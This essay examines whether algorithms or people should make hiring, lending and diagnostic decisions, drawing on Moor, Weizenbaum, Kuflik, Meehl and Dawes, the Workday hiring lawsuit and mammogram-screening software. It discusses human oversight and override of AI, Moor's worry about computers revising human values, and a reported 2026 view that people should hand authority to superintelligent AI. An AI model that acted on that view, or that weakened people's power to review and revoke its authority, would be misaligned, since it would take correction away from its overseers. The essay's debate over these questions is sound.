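# Algorithms or humans: who should make consequential selection and diagnostic decisions?

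## What does it mean to let an algorithm decide?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make, or help make, a decision that a person would otherwise make by judgement. The procedure, or algorithm, may be a points formula simple enough to work out on paper, a statistical model fitted to past cases, or a large language model. Employers use algorithms to sift job applications, lenders to approve loans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to read scans. These decisions are consequential because they substantially affect somebody's liberty, health, income, work or education. Some are selection decisions, which determine who gets a good or bears a burden, such as a job, a loan, a benefit or detention. Others are diagnostic decisions, which determine whether a person has a condition and, if so, which one.

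Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for a customer service job at Unum at 12:55 one morning, through a recruitment platform made by the software firm Workday, and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. His allegations appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), in which Judge Rita Lin thought it plausible to infer from rejections in the middle of the night that the decision was automated. No court has yet found that software turned him down. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says it "made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject. So the decider might be a recruiter, the employer that switched the screening on, Workday, or the software.

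The diagnostic case is newer. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray, as normal without a radiologist reading it. According to MedTech Dive, two radiologists usually read each mammogram in Europe, and at least one must still read every image the software does not class as normal. If a screening programme turns the feature on and the software clears a woman's scan, no doctor will have formed an opinion about her image, but some people will have chosen how certain the software must be to clear a scan, and others will have chosen to rely on it.

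### The ability to decide and the power to decide

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, drew two distinctions that help with both cases. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to make a choice, as when somebody picks a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and choosing based on that evaluation. A checkers player choosing a move decides in the broad sense.

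Moor argued that computers can decide things in the broad sense, not only in the narrow sense in which a tossed coin "decides" them. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula. It adjusted the weights over many games, some against itself, until it could beat a champion. Moor argued that using a formula does not disqualify the program, because a person could choose moves with the same formula, only more slowly, and we would still call that deciding. He argued that a lack of consciousness does not disqualify it either, because drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

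The argument applies better to Samuel's program than to much of the software that sorts people. A formula that rejects every applicant with fewer than 60 points produces a result without exploring alternatives. People did the investigating and evaluating earlier, when they chose what earns points and how many are enough. A model that has learned from past cases does more of the evaluating, but people still chose the outcome it predicts and the cut-off. When an algorithm is said to have decided, it has therefore often carried out only the last step, after people carried out most of the earlier ones.

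Lin drew a similar legal distinction. An employer who sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over forty has made that decision alone, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. Workday's tools do play a part if, as Mobley alleges, they recommend some candidates and reject others.

Moor also distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people are able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, which comes from an election. This distinction answers the common objection that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. Voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. Ability can be tested, but people confer power by delegating, which means giving a person or system the authority to settle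 a decision rather than asking for advice.

An algorithm's ability to make good decisions is separate from its power to make them. A hospital may run a diagnostic model in the background for a year, comparing its output with the doctors' reports, and the model may turn out to be excellent without deciding any patient's diagnosis. An employer may let a screening tool reject thousands of applicants even though nobody has tested whether it selects well.

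### Degrees of delegation

People can give an algorithm all or part of the power to decide. A scale on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary has nine levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At intermediate levels, it ranks options or recommends one, and at the highest, it acts and ignores the human. Five levels are enough for decisions about people.

An algorithm's smallest role is to give *advice*. It supplies a finding or a recommendation, and a person decides. Most software for reading mammograms has worked this way. Vara describes early tools that only marked a region for the radiologist to look at, and later ones that also graded how suspicious the region was.

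*Ranking* comes next. The algorithm puts cases in order or in bands, and a person chooses among them. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes a Workday feature that compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. For a recruiter who opens every application, the rating is advice. But if 400 people apply and the recruiter has time for only the top 20, the ranking has decided the outcome for the other 380.

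In a *decision subject to approval*, the algorithm proposes an outcome that takes effect only if a person agrees to it. People usually call this having a human in the loop. The SKYbrary scale also has a weaker version, in which the computer goes ahead unless someone vetoes the outcome within a set time, so a reviewer who is too busy to respond approves it by default.

A *decision open to appeal* takes effect without anyone's approval, and a person reviews it only if somebody asks. The aviation scale has no step for appeals because it describes only a computer and its operator, whereas hiring and benefit decisions affect a third party. An appeal can help that third party only if they know about the decision and have the time and grounds to contest it.

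A *final decision* is one that nobody will reconsider. An employer that uses software to reject applicants and gives them no way to request a review has fully delegated the decision, regardless of how its policy describes the software, though few institutions would describe their own arrangements this way.

One drawback of a single ladder is that it suggests every gain in automation is a loss of human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. Vara's product shows how that might look. The software reports normal scans on its own, while a monitoring system tracks cancer detection, recall rates and hardware changes at each site, and returns the site's scans to radiologists when the figures move outside set limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*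 credits the philosopher Arthur Kuflik with distinguishing between overriding a computer case by case and overriding it through periodic review. Periodic review can protect women who come to a site later, but it can't help a woman whose scan the software has just misread.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

"Who decided?" is partly a question about what should happen when the decision turns out wrong, and there people run three ideas together.

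The first is accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as fines, disciplinary measures or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can report to a parliament that does. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. A firm that publishes its software's error rates is therefore transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about them and it may face consequences.

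People also call organisations "accountable" as a compliment when they behave well. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. The mechanism is more useful here because one can check whether it exists.

An algorithm can supply at most part of the mechanism. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, could give a kind of explanation by showing which rules had led to its conclusion. But a program has no career, money or reputation to lose, and as Moor put it, "One cannot sue a computer." The actor in Bovens's sense therefore has to be a person or an organisation.

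A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Causing the outcome is not enough, since a falling branch can cause an injury without being to blame. The branch lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, describes as the capacity to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about it, and control one's conduct accordingly. Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. It typically requires fault, but under strict liability a manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody proves it was at fault.

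Blame, liability and accountability can fall on different parties, as a hypothetical that Lin put to Workday's lawyers shows. A vendor sells employers a screening tool that it knows, but they do not, screens out everyone who attended a historically black college. The vendor deserves blame. But if the law reached only the employers, it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers had no intent to discriminate. Lin closed this gap by holding that a vendor can count as the employer's agent. The blameless employers could still face a claim for disparate impact, which means that a practice falls much harder on a protected group and which requires no proof of intent. If one employer's board also demanded that its head of recruitment explain the shortlists, and could withhold her bonus, she would be accountable to the board even though she had done nothing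 to deserve blame and owed the applicants no damages.

### How selection differs from diagnosis

The woman with the mammogram either has a tumour or does not, whatever the software reports. A biopsy, the next round of screening or a lump may later show whether the report was right. She and her doctor both want it to be accurate.

In selection, jobs, loans and places are scarce, so accepting one applicant means rejecting another, and the employer's interests may differ from those of both. People also disagree about the criteria. An employer might want the applicant who will produce most this year, the one who will grow into the role, or the one whom others have unfairly passed over, and no later test will show which goal was right.

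Moor's contrast between clear and fuzzy standards describes part of the difference. Someone who bets on horses has a record of wins and losses, and if the record is good, it hardly matters whether the bettor can explain the choices. But it may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so anyone assessing the professor has to look at the reasons behind them. The more a decision resembles grading, the more the decision-maker has to be judged on reasons rather than on a record.

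The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Experts disagree about medicine too. In a preliminary evaluation, they found MYCIN's recommended therapies acceptable in 75 per cent of cases, and Moor noted that they could not always agree on the correct therapy. A diagnosis may also determine whether a patient qualifies for disability benefit. It then serves as a selection, and the patient may want one answer rather than another.

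When the correct answer later becomes known, two numbers describe how well a decider performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 women whose true condition later becomes known.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a radiologist | 90 | 495 | 585 |
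| Reported as normal | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent, and specificity is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95 per cent. Judging the software requires both measures, because a decider that called every mammogram normal would be right 99 per cent of the time and miss every cancer. Raising one also tends to lower the other. If the programme set the software to flag more mammograms, sensitivity might rise to 96 per cent while specificity fell to 90 per cent. That would catch six more cancers and flag another 495 healthy women. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer and how bad it is to alarm a healthy woman, which the counts don't measure.

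An employer cannot complete such a table. If it hires 20 of its 400 applicants and 15 of them are doing well a year later, it knows that three quarters of its hires worked out. To calculate sensitivity, it would need to know how many of all 400 would have done well, and to calculate specificity, how many would have done badly, but it never saw the other 380 do the job. Similarly, a bank cannot observe whether the people it refused loans would have repaid them, and a court cannot observe whether the defendants it detained would have stayed out of trouble. The employer's figures don't show which applicants were wrongly rejected, whether a recruiter or an algorithm rejected them.

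## Are there decisions that computers should never make?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that computers should never make some decisions, even if a complete record of their past decisions were excellent. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed remarks back into questions. He was shocked that a psychiatrist, Kenneth Colby, seriously imagined handing part of a psychiatrist's work to such a program. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even get some of them right. But he argued that people still ought not to give computers such tasks, because they would reach their answers "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing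 to accept".

This is a stronger claim than that computers make bad judges. If it is right, no amount of testing could qualify one.

### Weizenbaum's reasons

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered a hostile review by McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he argued that its intelligence must remain alien to a certain range of human affairs, because it learns from its own dealings with the world and these necessarily differ from a human upbringing. A judge wondering whether a burglar's remorse is sincere can draw on having felt remorse, and probably on having faked it. A program might pass the same sentence without any such experience.

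Weizenbaum had a second reason, which applied to therapy. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient. Surgeons have to keep a psychological distance from the body they are cutting, he argued, but nobody should ever encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects. He feared that treatment by computer would do this, and that the resulting view of human beings would damage the wider culture.

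In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) disputed both points. He argued that different experience does not prevent understanding, because people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. He also argued that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it doesn't cure anyone. McCarthy thought it was too early to build a computer psychotherapist, but he asked whether it would be immoral to try if researchers tested the program for efficacy and side effects, as they would any other treatment.

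The first of these replies is weak. People who cannot see or hear still have bodies, families and fears, and Weizenbaum's computer had none of these. The second is better, since a trial could measure whether patients come to think of themselves as objects. A trial could not so easily measure the harm to culture, because patients treated by the program and those treated by a human therapist would live in the same culture.

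### Moor's reply

Moor answers that a computer's competence at a given intellectual task is an empirical question, which neither enthusiasts nor critics should settle in advance. In 1979 he thought that for most kinds of decision, nobody knew whether computers would ever match people. There is now evidence for some kinds of work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

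Moor would test a computer's competence by its track record where standards are clear, as in betting, and by its justifications where they are fuzzy, as in grading. He adds that justifications matter even under clear standards if the record is missing or nobody trusts it. Employers face this problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

Sentencing and psychiatry involve decisions under fuzzy standards, so Moor would judge a computer's competence at them by the reasons it gives. He can conceive of a program that supports its verdicts with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, or its diagnoses with instructive clinical observations. Perhaps no program ever will, but one conceivable exception is enough to refute Weizenbaum's claim that the bases of a computer's decisions must always be unacceptable. Moor also objects that Weizenbaum never says what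 a "basis" is. It could be the machine's internal operation or the justification it gives, and Weizenbaum has not shown that either must be unacceptable. If a computer did outperform people, Moor expects that it would work differently from them internally.

Moor thinks Weizenbaum's argument from alienness confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat the members of an isolated community better than anyone born there, and a computer that has never had a bacterial infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. An informed outsider can be competent to decide, though there may be good reasons to deny an outsider that power.

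Large language models strengthen this reply because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing about guilt, illness and grief, which makes them much better informed outsiders than any program of the 1970s. They also weaken it, because a model that can write a persuasive justification for a prison sentence can often write an equally persuasive one for probation. If it can, a persuasive justification is poor evidence that the model chose well, and assessors would need to check whether its verdicts are consistent across similar cases.

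Moor's empiricism is also an argument against trusting computers too readily. He imagines a company spokesman announcing that the computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only listed the fifth of the workforce with the least seniority. He argues that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously tested the computer's competence at making that decision.

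The reply doesn't address Weizenbaum's worry about how it affects people to have a machine judge or treat them. A program could have that effect however competent it was. Moor accepts that a question of values remains after the question of competence is settled, and he approaches it by looking for a rule.

### Three maxims and a prohibition

He considers three candidate rules that begin "computers should never" and, for each, looks for a case in which following the rule would be worse than breaking it.

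The first rule would forbid computers to make any decision that humans want to make. This is partly right, because people enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe they put on first would be a pointless intrusion even if it chose well. But some doctors might want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better. If leaving these decisions to the computer saved many lives and prevented much suffering, Moor thinks there would be a powerful moral argument for doing so, whatever the doctors preferred.

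The second would forbid computers to make any decision that humans can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are certain kinds of factory work and long space voyages, which can be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions than to make people do them. These examples don't transfer easily to selection. Reading 400 job applications is tedious too, but automating it would spare the recruiter, while the worse decisions would largely harm the applicants.

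The third, which Moor calls the most reasonable, would forbid computers to make decisions that humans cannot override. He objects by supposing that computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override them. There would then be a persuasive argument for not allowing overrides.

All three maxims therefore describe considerations that usually matter but are sometimes outweighed. Moor himself thinks people should find out, in each situation, whether a computer would better promote their values and goals. This leads him to his one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be or what priority each should have. Examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People judge every other decision by these norms, and there are no further norms by which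 to judge them. Since we want computers to work for our ends, we don't want them changing those ends, for example by putting the welfare of computers ahead of ours.

This fits the rest of Moor's argument, because people can check a computer's diagnoses against biopsies but would have nothing to check its choice of ultimate values against. He did not think the prohibition would restrict computers much, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

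### Who decides what a good employee is?

The ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that computers cannot be kept out of the choice of values, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making.

Before designers can build a hiring model, they have to decide what it should predict, because personnel files contain no direct measure of who is a good employee. They might use first-year sales, whether a person stayed for two years, or managers' ratings. Suppose they combine the first two. Applicant A has a predicted sales score of 90 out of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of staying for two years. Applicant B has a sales score of 70 and an 80 per cent chance of staying. If sales make up four fifths of the total and staying one fifth, A gets 80 points and B gets 72. If the two count equally, A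 gets 65 and B gets 75. A scores higher whenever sales carry more than two thirds of the weight, and the designers could not work out what the weight ought to be by learning more about A or B.

If the designers set the weight themselves, Moor could say that people have made the value choice and the computer has only applied it. But if they train the model on managers' ratings instead, it learns which characteristics go with high ratings. If managers marked down staff who left at five to collect their children, the model may learn to mark down applicants who resemble those staff. Nobody at the firm decided that this resemblance should count against applicants, and perhaps nobody knows that it does. An employer who asks a large language model to pick the best 20 of 400 CVs leaves even more of the value choice to the model, which has to supply a meaning for "best".

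Moor could reply that his prohibition covers only basic values, and that sales and staff turnover are just means to an employer's ends. But the prohibition also covers priorities among basic values, and hiring involves those. For example, an employer has to weigh prosperity against fairness when deciding how much expected output to sacrifice to give a chance to someone whom others have unfairly passed over. Choosing a cut-off is a value choice too, because it depends on which kind of mistake the employer would rather make. Moor was right that people seldom revise their list of basic values, but they constantly have to rank the values on it. A model that sorts applicants also ranks those values, whether or not anyone specified how.

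So Johnson's objection succeeds against the prohibition as Moor wrote it, but not against a weaker rule that the people who use the software should choose its target and the main trade-offs themselves, and be able to say what they chose. Under this rule, they couldn't just ask for "the best 20", and the employer who trained a model on ratings would have to find out what it had learned to reward. The rule can't guarantee that people make every value choice, because designers won't foresee every conflict between the things they care about.

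### Transferring authority and abdicating it

Arthur Kuflik would call the designers' decisions in this example fundamental. In *Computers in control* (1999), he contrasts such decisions with the computer's "implementational" decisions, which apply a strategy that people have chosen. Moor suggested to him that programs can evolve beyond what their programmers wrote, so the original human choices may no longer matter much. Kuflik replied that whoever made the program capable of evolving still bears the ultimate responsibility for what it does. This reply identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't show that those people chose the values the program ended up with. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the problem of whether it is fair to blame people for results they could not foresee.

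Kuflik thinks responsible people can give a computer a large role in making decisions, provided they defer to it as a sensible patient defers to a doctor. The patient makes a reasonably informed judgment that the doctor knows more, and then follows advice without checking every step. But the patient stops deferring if the doctor turns up drunk, rambles, and prescribes something bizarre. Kuflik argues that people who delegate a decision to a computer must likewise be ready to review its performance from time to time and to take the role away, which he calls background oversight. Transferring authority is rational if the evidence supports it and the people who transfer it keep this power. It becomes abdication if they arrange things so that nobody can review or revoke the computer's authority.

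Kuflik's reason is that computers and the people who build them are fallible. Testing does not remove the problem. He cites an analysis of a 100-line program with 38 million possible paths, about 500,000 of which it could follow with valid data. He also recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave a patient in Texas a fatal overdose because of a software error. When the man cried out, a technician flatly denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik concludes that staff should have been ready to believe the patient and switch the machine off, not that they should have administered the radiation by hand.

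This bears on Moor's third maxim. Kuflik imagines an airliner whose computer flies more reliably than any pilot. The pilot would be wrong to override it in the hope of saving 5 per cent on fuel. But if the plane is heading straight for the side of a mountain, it would be absurd not to intervene just because the computer is more reliable overall. A system can be better overall and still be worse in particular situations that people can recognise. The soaring accident rate Moor describes is a good reason not to let drivers take over whenever they like, but it doesn't rule out an emergency stop for unmistakable failures. Similarly, hiring software might outperform recruiters in general but give no points to anyone whose CV is a scanned image. An employer could safely let recruiters correct that error without letting them rearrange every shortlist.

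Kuflik accepts that in rare cases it may be better to give up even the emergency stop, but he thinks no responsible person can give up background oversight. He doubts that Moor really disagrees, since Moor also says that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it is better to use one.

Keeping this power takes people who can tell when the program is wrong, as well as a clause in a contract. Kuflik warns that if people rely on a program so heavily that they lose touch with the experience that went into it, they magnify their own fallibility. An engineer with no feel for a structure won't notice that the computer's figures for it are absurd. Similarly, a firm that has not chosen anyone by hand for ten years could still cancel its software, but it may have nobody left who can spot a bad shortlist and judge when to do so.

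He is also more cautious than Moor about accepting worse decisions to spare people tedious work, which he allows if mistakes would not seriously affect anyone's life or health. And he thinks some activities should stay with people even if computers do them better. Having a program choose, order and pay for the perfect birthday present for your mother would defeat much of the point of giving her one, because a present partly expresses that you thought about her. Reading a mammogram doesn't seem to be like this, since the patient wants someone or something to find the tumour. Psychotherapy might be, if the patient benefits partly from another person's effort to understand. This supports Weizenbaum's objection better than alienness did, though the case has to be argued separately for each kind of decision.

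### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about the same question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI that far surpasses human intelligence). On this view, people would be unreasonable, and perhaps even wrong, to keep control after AI had proved better at curing disease or averting disaster. Its proponents point to self-driving cars, an example Moor used in 1979. Mills connected the view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that people would want to turn cases over to AI when lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that in many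 cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rivals had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

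On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei replied in a post that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). His view of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software was "mixed". He thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases because it would save lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some uses (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control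 of the future* (2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Moor distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide, and the dispute is about whether the first justifies the second. According to Mills, Anthropic employees argue that people should let AI decide because it will decide better. Wang and Altman object to giving AI that power, and neither objection depends on AI deciding badly. Amodei also separates ability from power when he says that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that efficiency can't justify giving up self-determination. He is stricter here than Moor, who thought that computers might one day make the major decisions about running society, and that human life might be much better for it, as long as people kept control of the basic values.

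The line between governing and completing a task is harder to draw for the decisions most people are likely to face. Software that processes a disability claim from application form to refusal letter completes a task, but it also exercises a government's power over a citizen. If its designers left it to infer the meaning of "unable to work" from old case files, it has also set part of the policy.

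## Should the more accurate decider always decide?

Some Anthropic employees, according to Axios, think people should let AI decide because it will decide better. Psychologists have defended a narrower version of this argument since the 1950s. They were writing about parole, university admissions and psychiatric diagnosis, and about formulas simple enough for a clerk to apply. The argument has three premises:

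1. Mistakes in consequential decisions harm people.
2. For some of these decisions, one available decider makes fewer mistakes than the other.
3. Somebody who knows this and still chooses the decider that makes more mistakes needs to justify the extra harm.

An institution should therefore let the more accurate decider make a decision unless it has a good reason not to. In Moor's terms, greater ability creates a presumption in favour of power. This presumption can favour humans or algorithms, since a careful recruiter may be more accurate than a bad algorithm.

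### Why formulas beat experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, opened the modern debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether it is better for an expert to form an overall impression of the facts in a person's file, perhaps with colleagues, or for a clerk to put those facts into a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that about 20 studies had compared the two methods by 1954, and that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one.

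In one of these studies, from 1941, psychiatrists predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A researcher also made predictions, using a scale that combined 30 ratings of each patient. The scale was correct about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent, calculated from the figures Grove and Meehl give for each outcome. But some of the ratings were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

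The psychologist Robyn Dawes explained results like this by arguing that people are good at picking out the facts that matter but bad at combining them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, and the ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. The features the doctors had recorded did predict survival time once a researcher put them into a statistical model.

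Human judges are less accurate partly because they are inconsistent. In another study that Dawes reports, 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. A researcher built a formula to imitate each psychologist, and 26 of the 29 formulas matched the later diagnosis better than the psychologist they imitated. Each formula always applied the psychologist's usual weighting of the test results, which the psychologist sometimes departed from.

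A linear formula multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes showed that equal weights can do as well or better, provided the facts are on a common scale and each points in the right direction. At the University of Oregon, he compared how well different methods predicted the ratings that psychology staff later gave 111 graduate students. He measured each method by its correlation with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgments scored 0.19, though only 23 students had usable scores from the committee. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college scored 0.38. The same formula with equal weights scored 0.48. Fitted weights can do worse because they partly reflect accidents of the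 sample they come from.

### How large is the difference?

The evidence had grown considerably by the 1990s. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl report that the pool held 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on outcomes as different as cancer recovery, parole violation and business failure. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most studies it had less. They counted a difference as meaningful if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The eight had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience didn't make much difference to the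 results.

Grove and Meehl count ties in accuracy in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But in a tie, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either decider. An institution that values human decisions for some other reason can then keep them without causing more mistakes, if it is willing to pay for them.

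Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) did a similar analysis for work and education in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They combined 25 samples from 17 studies, again making sure that the formula never used information the experts lacked. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and later outcomes.

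| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring three in ten applicants would lose about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its selection system could bring if experts, rather than a formula, combined the information. However, the evidence is thinner than for the wider comparison, and the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under their strictest correction for overfitted weights.

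Formulas predict poorly too. For job performance, the formula accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the experts for about 8 per cent, figures obtained by squaring the correlations. A dean once dismissed a similar comparison by telling Dawes, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest of the variation; much of a career depends on luck. He suspected that people overrate expert judgment because it doesn't come with a number showing how little it predicts.

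Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) report that practitioners and policy makers seldom combine information mechanically, even though doing so matches or outperforms holistic judgment in hiring and educational selection. One common defence of the expert is that formulas leave out rare but decisive facts. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows about the cast should overrule the formula. Kuflik's imagined airliner heading for a mountain is a similar case.

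Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it helps experts much. Suppose an expert and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and disagree about 20 of them. They are equally accurate on the other 80, so the expert would be more accurate overall if he or she were right about more than ten of the 20. Since studies show that experts are generally not more accurate overall, they must generally be right in no more than half of their disagreements with the formula. A hip cast is easy to verify and everyone knows what it prevents, but a parole board's sense that an offender has changed is less reliable and less closely tied to the outcome. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that experts may make some good overrides based on special facts, with the gains offset by a larger number of careless disagreements. They therefore recommend that experts overrule a formula only when the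 evidence is very clear.

None of this shows that a large language model would do better than a recruiter. Grove and Meehl count a method as mechanical only if its predictions are precisely reproducible, and consistency is a large part of why formulas predict better than people. A model that rates the same CV "strong" on Monday and "fair" on Tuesday doesn't have that advantage. They also point out that an interpretation isn't a statistical prediction just because a computer printed it. An employer that wants to justify using a language model by its accuracy needs to compare the model with its own recruiters on the same applicants.

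### Is it unethical to use the worse predictor?

Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of mere numbers, without an interview. She thought this was "horribly unfair" and asked how they could possibly tell what she was like. Dawes thought they couldn't, even with an interview. An undergraduate grade average records about three and a half years of work, and he considered it a "cognitive conceit" and unethical to believe, without evidence, that one can do better in a half-hour interview. He argued that if adding up a few numbers is the best way to select or diagnose people, doing anything else is "cheating the people we serve".

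Grove and Meehl agree. They write that when people's freedom, careers and health are at stake, using the less efficient procedure is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". They are especially critical of the complaint that formulas treat people as objects. They argue that a practitioner who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is treating the client as a means to the practitioner's own emotional ends. The philosophers Bishop and Trout say experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases over to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

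The charge of cheating fits diagnosis better than selection. A patient goes to a doctor for an accurate answer, and a doctor who knowingly gives a less accurate one lets the patient down. But the woman at the fair was not the psychology department's client, and a more accurate admissions formula would chiefly benefit the department and the applicants who scored above her. Dawes has a better argument for using the formula in selection. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score, who might have shown an equally impressive talent had anybody looked. In selection, then, the duty to use the better predictor is mainly a duty to be fair to the people a worse one would displace.

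### Fewer mistakes can mean more harm

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people are ill, and a clinic must choose between two deciders. Decider A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. Decider B has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent.

| | Decider A | Decider B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 45 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 65 |
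| Correct decisions | 90% | 93.5% |

B is right more often. But if missing an illness is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors do 10*c* + 90 units of harm and B's do 20*c* + 45, so A does less harm whenever *c* is greater than 4.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the totals are 190 for A and 245 for B. If it is twice as bad, they are 110 and 85, and the clinic should choose B.

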